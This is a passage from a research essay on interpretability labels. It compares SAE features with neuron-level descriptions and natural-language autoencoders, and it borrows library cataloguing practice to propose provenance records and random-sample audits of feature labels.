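A much larger change would be to stop using SAE features and study a model's individual neurons directly, which several papers from 2026 argue is possible. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that descriptions of a model's computation based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on SAE features. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputes the standard view that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these activations have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one job.

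In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. A judge who read a description could tell texts that activated the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy, though random texts contain few near misses. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activity token by token. Replacing a switched-off neuron's activity with the simulated activity undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.

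Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description from 2024, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention "John".

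Researchers still disagree about how much easier this would make it to interpret a model. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of certain neurons at each token and found that the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, 21.5% in the largest Gemma 3 model against 37.9% in the smallest. But the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, so someone explaining its behaviour would have far more labels to read.

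Returning to neurons would not make existing SAE labels false, but researchers would use them less. They couldn't copy the labels to neurons, because one SAE feature can combine the activity of many neurons. They could still reuse the wording as candidate terms for a controlled vocabulary, since a collection of millions of labels records the patterns that explainers have recognised in language models. Researchers would also need to check older neuron labels, since many, like the one for the "John" neuron, describe only the input.

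Neuron labels would have a clear advantage over SAE labels because neurons are part of the model and don't depend on the random seed of a second network. The labels may also stay accurate after fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further for a particular purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron before and after fine-tuning and report that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. If so, old labels could help an auditor understand the new behaviour, although the auditor would have to retest any neuron that had changed. A model trained from scratch would still need new labels.

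### Descriptions without a dictionary

Researchers could also do without lasting labels. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into parts, and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey describes translating a model's internal activity into text as tractable, but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

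*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic used to explain activations in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. One copy of the model under study describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The system writes a new description for every activation, so no stored label can go out of date.

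The wording can still change. The reward depends on whether the second copy can use the description, and doesn't directly require people to understand it. A word could in principle take on an unusual meaning, as long as both copies used it the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is reassuring but doesn't show that each word kept its meaning.

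Free descriptions would also make audits harder to compare over time. An auditor with a fixed feature and label can count how often the feature is active this year and last year. If a newly trained system writes free descriptions instead, the word "deceptive" might appear more often because the audited model changed or because the system's vocabulary did. The auditor could check by having the old and new systems describe the same saved activations, provided the activations came from the same model.

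### A new labeller for an old feature

The same check would work for explainers. In van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, replacing the explainer mattered less than changing the examples. But the two explainers they compared date from about the same time, so the result doesn't show what would happen if researchers replaced either with a much stronger model several years later.

People can also change their minds about a network that hasn't changed. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a group of connected neurons in an image model called InceptionV1, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several unrelated dog neurons. They and their colleagues presented it as an example of superposition. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later part of the network uses that combination of dog neurons to detect cars. Unlike Hurwitz's indexers, who repeated their work after a few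 months under the same rules, Cammarata returned to this example with different tools and a different theory. This is one case, and Cammarata uses it to argue for the new theory, so it can't show how often such reversals happen.

In larger comparisons, several things change at once. Cammarata reports that an automatic labelling project at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The recent estimate of 90% comes from a different model, better tools and a different definition of success, so we can't tell from these figures how much explainers have improved.

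To measure the effect of a new explainer, a researcher could save a few hundred features with their snippets and the exact prompt, have the old and new explainers each label every feature twice, and compare which texts the labels cover. The researcher would have to run the old explainer before its provider withdrew it. If two runs of the old explainer overlap by 62%, and the old and new explainers overlap by 60%, the replacement has changed very little. If the old and new explainers overlap by only 35%, the old and new labels aren't comparable, and the researcher should relabel the whole dictionary before counting or searching across it.

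## What should be recorded with a label so that others can check it?

To check a feature's label, a reader needs a record of which feature it describes, where the label came from, what evidence supports it and how it has changed. Public records of features contain some of this information, and libraries have ways to record most of the rest. Much of it takes almost no effort to store, because the labelling program already has it. Testing labels takes more effort, so it makes sense to test a random sample from each dictionary and keep full records only for the features that a published claim depends on.

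### What one public record contains

Neuronpedia has a page for a feature in an SAE for the small model Pythia-70M. The label is "terms related to metadata standards and practices in library and information sciences". The page also gives these details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Pythia-70M-Deduped, 0-MLP-SM, feature 28256 |
| Place in the model | Output of the MLP component in the first layer |
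| Labelling method | oai_token-act-pair |
| Explainer | GPT-4o mini, started by an account called @bot |
| Texts searched for activations | 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens, from a version of the Pile, a large text collection |
| How often the feature is active | 0.074% of tokens |
| Tokens it promotes most | "annually", "assadors", "lot" and others |

The prompts contain about 4.2 million tokens, so a feature active on 0.074% of them would activate about 3,100 times. In Boggust and colleagues' version of this labelling method, the explainer receives five examples. If Neuronpedia used a similar number, the label is based on a tiny fraction of the feature's activations, and the page doesn't identify which ones.

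The label conflicts with the feature's location in the model. Each layer of a Pythia model has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP component, which processes each token separately. Both work on the same input, which in the first layer contains only the current token. This feature is in the first layer's MLP output, so it can't depend on context. It must respond to the token "metadata" just as strongly in a library manual as in a guide to digital photos. It may detect tokens that are common in library science, but it can't detect whether a text is about library science. A checker could get a complete list of the tokens that activate the feature by running each of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens through the first layer once.

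Other checks need information that the page doesn't show, such as a score, a date and a list of the texts given to the explainer. The page also doesn't state whether the label describes the feature's input or its output, although the promoted tokens have no obvious connection with libraries. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*, a page about the labelling method, gives the settings only as the default prompts from the "main branch", the current version of the code. Developers can change that code, so someone who repeats the procedure next year might use a different prompt. The name "gpt-4o-mini" doesn't identify the explainer's exact version either, though some other labels on the site name a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, anyone can get features, labels and activations through a public programming interface, but the interface can't supply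 details that weren't saved.

A label should be recorded with the name of the model that wrote it, so that readers know another model might label the feature differently. For feature 3553 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2B, Neuronpedia lists three labels that different models wrote using the same method. GPT-4o mini's label was about economic agreements or negotiations, GPT-4o's was about names of places, and GPT-4 Turbo's was about places and other proper nouns. The excerpt shown with all three labels comes from a reference to the journal *Science of the Total Environment* and doesn't clearly support any of them.

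The method's name can also explain why labels seem to conflict. Neuronpedia has three labels for feature 4469 of a transcoder, a relative of the SAE, for Gemma 2 2B. One label describes code, databases and queries, while the other two describe the word "record". Both methods behind the "record" labels have "logits" in their names, so they presumably also gave their explainers the tokens that the feature promotes. The ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "record". The first label therefore probably describes the feature's input, and the other two describe its output.

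### What libraries record about their descriptions

A checker needs to know the rules behind a description to decide whether it is wrong. Syracuse University's *Subject Heading*, a guide for cataloguers, cites the Library of Congress's rule to assign headings for topics that make up at least 20% of a work. The guide gives six headings as an appropriate maximum and ten as the library's own limit. These numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but they give reviewers a common standard. A policy for features could require, for example, that a label fit at least 80% of a random sample of activating texts. Without such a rule, one reviewer may fail a label that another would pass, and nobody can tell which reviewer followed the labeller's instructions.

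Libraries also record the evidence for their terms. When cataloguers propose a new subject heading, the Library of Congress (2015) asks them to support every part of it, including its wording, synonyms, broader terms and scope note. Editors use the citations to review the proposal, and later cataloguers use them to understand what the heading means. The library's specialists used to complete some unfinished proposals, but no longer have time and now send them back. Staff at a site with millions of features would be even less able to reconstruct missing evidence, so the site should prompt people for it when they submit a label.

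Cataloguers can record unsuccessful searches too. The Library of Congress' *675* (2022) describes a field for sources that contained nothing about the subject. Its example for Skarvsnes, a place in Antarctica, lists four geographical reference works. A feature's record could likewise list tests without a result, such as strengthening the feature and seeing no clear effect on the output. If the record left these tests out, the next researcher couldn't tell whether anyone had tried them.

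History notes connect old wording with new. In an example from the Library of Congress' *688* (2001), the heading "Child abuse" dates from 1975 and replaced "Cruelty to children", which cataloguers had used since 1952. According to the National Library of Medicine's *MeSH XML Data Elements*, MeSH terms have permanent identifiers, but the notes on previous indexing refer to older terms by name, and the library doesn't update these references when a name changes. When the library moved MeSH to a new system in 1999, it gave many terms without a creation date the date January 1, 1999, which a user could easily mistake for the real one. Notes on features should therefore refer to identifiers, and unknown dates should be marked as unknown.

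MEDLINE's field for indexing method had a similar problem with blanks. In 2018, the National Library of Medicine (NLM) began marking records "Automated" if software had chosen the terms and "Curated" if a person had then reviewed them. It left the field blank for about 22 million records indexed by people. The NLM Technical Bulletin's *Incorporating Values for Indexing Method in MEDLINE/PubMed XML* (2018) explains that researchers who train software on MEDLINE need to separate people's choices from a program's. In 2025, the library added the value "Manual" and applied it to all the blank records, according to NLM's *Attribute*.

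The Library of Congress made much the same correction to a field that records the origin of catalogue data. The field began in 2012 for machine-generated data only and gained a value for human work in 2020 (Library of Congress, *883*, 2020). Public sites that list features could avoid a later correction by including explicit values for human, machine and mixed labels from the start.

This field can also hold the program's name, the date, the organisation that ran it and a confidence value from 0 to 1. In one example, version 0.1 of a program assigned a library classification number with a confidence of 0.75. That confidence value is of little use unless users know how the program calculated it, so a test score with a description of the test would be more useful for features. The term "curated" is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the curator changed anything.

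### A fuller record for the same feature

The notes that accompany the hand-written labels for *Sparse Feature Circuits* contain information that the labels leave out. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* reports that 39 of the 70 qualifying notes contain a hedge such as "mostly", "sometimes", "includes" or "except". "Includes" and "except" state what the label covers, while other hedges may express doubt about the evidence. One note on a plural-noun feature does both. It places the feature mainly in the objects of prepositional phrases, then adds "not sure if spurious". The information about where the feature occurs belongs in a scope field, where it can guide anyone who applies the label, and the doubt should prompt someone to run a test.

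The table below is a possible record for feature 28256. Entries marked "real" come from Neuronpedia's page. Those marked "illustrative" are invented.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifier | Pythia-70M-Deduped, 0-MLP-SM, feature 28256 | Real |
| Label | Terms related to metadata standards and practices in library and information sciences | Real |
| Aliases | Cataloguing terms; bibliographic data | Illustrative |
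| Scope | The tokens "metadata", "catalog" and "bibli", in any context | Illustrative |
| Exclusions | Texts about libraries without these tokens | Illustrative |
| Role | Input; strengthening the feature had no clear effect on the output | Illustrative |
| Texts searched | 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens; active on 0.074% of tokens | Real |
| Texts the explainer read | Prompts 118, 2047, 9310, 15522 and 30081, chosen for strongest activation | Illustrative |
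| Detection scores | 88% with random non-activating texts; 59% with near misses about libraries | Illustrative |
| Nearest confusable features | 7415, "file formats"; 19860, "library buildings" | Illustrative |
| Labeller | GPT-4o mini, oai_token-act-pair | Real |
| Versions | Explainer: July 2024; prompt: version 3 | Illustrative |
| Date | 12 November 2024 | Illustrative |
| Changes | 3 February 2026: reviewer proposed "tokens common in library metadata, in any context" | Illustrative |

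The lower detection score shows that a judge reading the label expects the feature to respond to library science in general, so the reviewer has a reason to change the wording. The next checker can use the confusable features to choose texts for discrimination scoring, which tests a label against the feature's neighbours.

The details should also stay with the label when someone exports it. The Library of Congress notes that people may build datasets from individual catalogue fields instead of whole records, and that such datasets are easier to understand if they include the data's origin. A spreadsheet of feature labels would need at least the identifier, explainer and role in the same row as each label.

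### Checking a dictionary by random sample

A full record helps someone check one label. To estimate how many labels in a whole dictionary are faulty, researchers can check a random sample. If n is the number of labels checked and p is the share with a fault, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Parkhamchuk and Payne found faults in 19 of 50 labels, or 38%. If those 50 had been a random sample, the margin would be about 13 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 25% to 51%. At the same fault rate, larger samples would give these margins:

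| Labels checked | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 13 |
| 100 | 10 |
| 200 | 7 |
| 360 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 |

The size of the dictionary hardly affects how many labels need checking. A sample of 360 gives almost the same margin of error for 16,384 features as for 50 million. Only small collections need fewer checks, and for a group of 200 features, about 130 would be enough for a margin of five points.

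However, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the first 50 features in the dictionary instead of a random sample. This could bias their result if label quality varies with a feature's number. Training usually leaves features in no particular order, but some designs, called Matryoshka SAEs, train the first part of the dictionary to rebuild activations without the rest, which tends to put general features first. People who browse a public site may also start with low numbers and improve those labels. Meng and colleagues' trained labeller agreed with Neuronpedia much more often on features from the start of a dictionary than on two larger sets. The sets may have differed in other ways, but the gap is a good reason not to treat the first features as typical.

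Amar-Zifkin and colleagues' audit of MEDLINE is a better model. They used the field for the indexing method to draw a random sample of records that no person had indexed or reviewed. Their fault rate of 47% has a margin of about 3.7 points. An audit of feature labels could follow similar steps:

1. Define the collection, such as all labels by one explainer in one dictionary, and write down what counts as a fault.
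2. Try the rules on about ten labels outside the sample. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues' trial showed that the librarians couldn't judge articles outside clinical health.
3. Choose features with a random number generator, and publish its starting value so that others can draw the same sample.
4. Have two people study each feature separately and write down its main aspects before they see the label.
5. Settle disagreements without revealing who gave which answer.
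6. Publish every judgement, the fault rate, its margin and the number of features left out.

The number of items left out of a check can change what the result means. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues' result, for example, applies only to clinical articles with enough information to judge. If reviewers skip the confusing features in an audit, the labels will probably look better than they are. Some features also never activate, including 15% of those in Paulo and colleagues' dictionary for Gemma 2 9B. At that rate, a researcher would need to draw about 425 features to check 360 labels.

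An audit of several dictionaries has to account for their sizes. Suppose reviewers check 180 labels from a dictionary of 16,000 features and find 20% faulty, then check 180 from a dictionary of 131,000 features and find 40% faulty. The simple average is 30%, but about 38% of all the labels are likely to be faulty, because most features are in the larger dictionary. Amar-Zifkin and colleagues avoided most of this problem by taking equal samples from days with similar numbers of articles.

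The margin of error accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for reviewers' mistakes. A general sample also reveals little about rare subjects. If 40 features in a dictionary of 65,000 concern deception, a random sample of 360 has about an 80% chance of including none of them. The National Library of Medicine reviews random sets of automatically indexed records as well as sets selected for known difficulties, such as genes, ambiguous terms and clinical trials. Auditors of feature labels could likewise check the features that matter most for safety in addition to a random sample, and report the two results separately.

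### Which features need a full record?

The easiest fields to record are those that the labelling program already has, such as the identifier, the prompt, the date and the texts given to the explainer. Storing the positions of forty snippets for each of the 50 million features and other directions on Neuronpedia, at eight bytes per position, would take 16 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary phone. Sites therefore have little reason not to save these details for every new label.

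Scoring labels costs more than generating them. At the prices Paulo and colleagues listed in 2024, labelling 50 million features would cost about $10,000 and detection scoring about $294,000. These costs may keep falling. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods.

People's time is harder to reduce. At five minutes per feature, two reviewers would need 60 hours in total for a sample of 360. If a full record takes an hour of human work, one person would need almost eight years to complete the records for a dictionary of 16,384 features. The National Library of Medicine has to make a similar choice. According to Giustini and colleagues, its curators concentrate on important journals, special publication types and complex or popular subjects. A reasonable division for features would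 be:

| Features | What to record |
|---|---|
| All | The details that the labelling program already has |
| A random sample from each dictionary | Two reviewers' judgements as well |
| Those on which a published claim rests | The full record, including near-miss scores and tests of the output |

A claim depends on a label if the claim would fail when the label is wrong. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the researchers switched off features they judged irrelevant and measured directly how much the profession classifier improved. That result would hold even if some labels were wrong. But the explanation that the classifier had relied on features for gender depends on what those features represent. Writing full records for all 67 features in the classifier's circuit, including the 12 the researchers kept, would take less than two weeks at an hour each.

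If researchers record only these features, they may miss important ones. They often choose features by reading labels, so they may ignore an important feature with a misleading label, and nobody will then write a full record for it. As a precaution, they can also test a random sample of the features that were active in the experiment but that they left out. If none of 60 sampled features matters, the share of left-out features that matter is probably below 5%, because with a share of 5% or more, the chance of finding none would be at most about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰).
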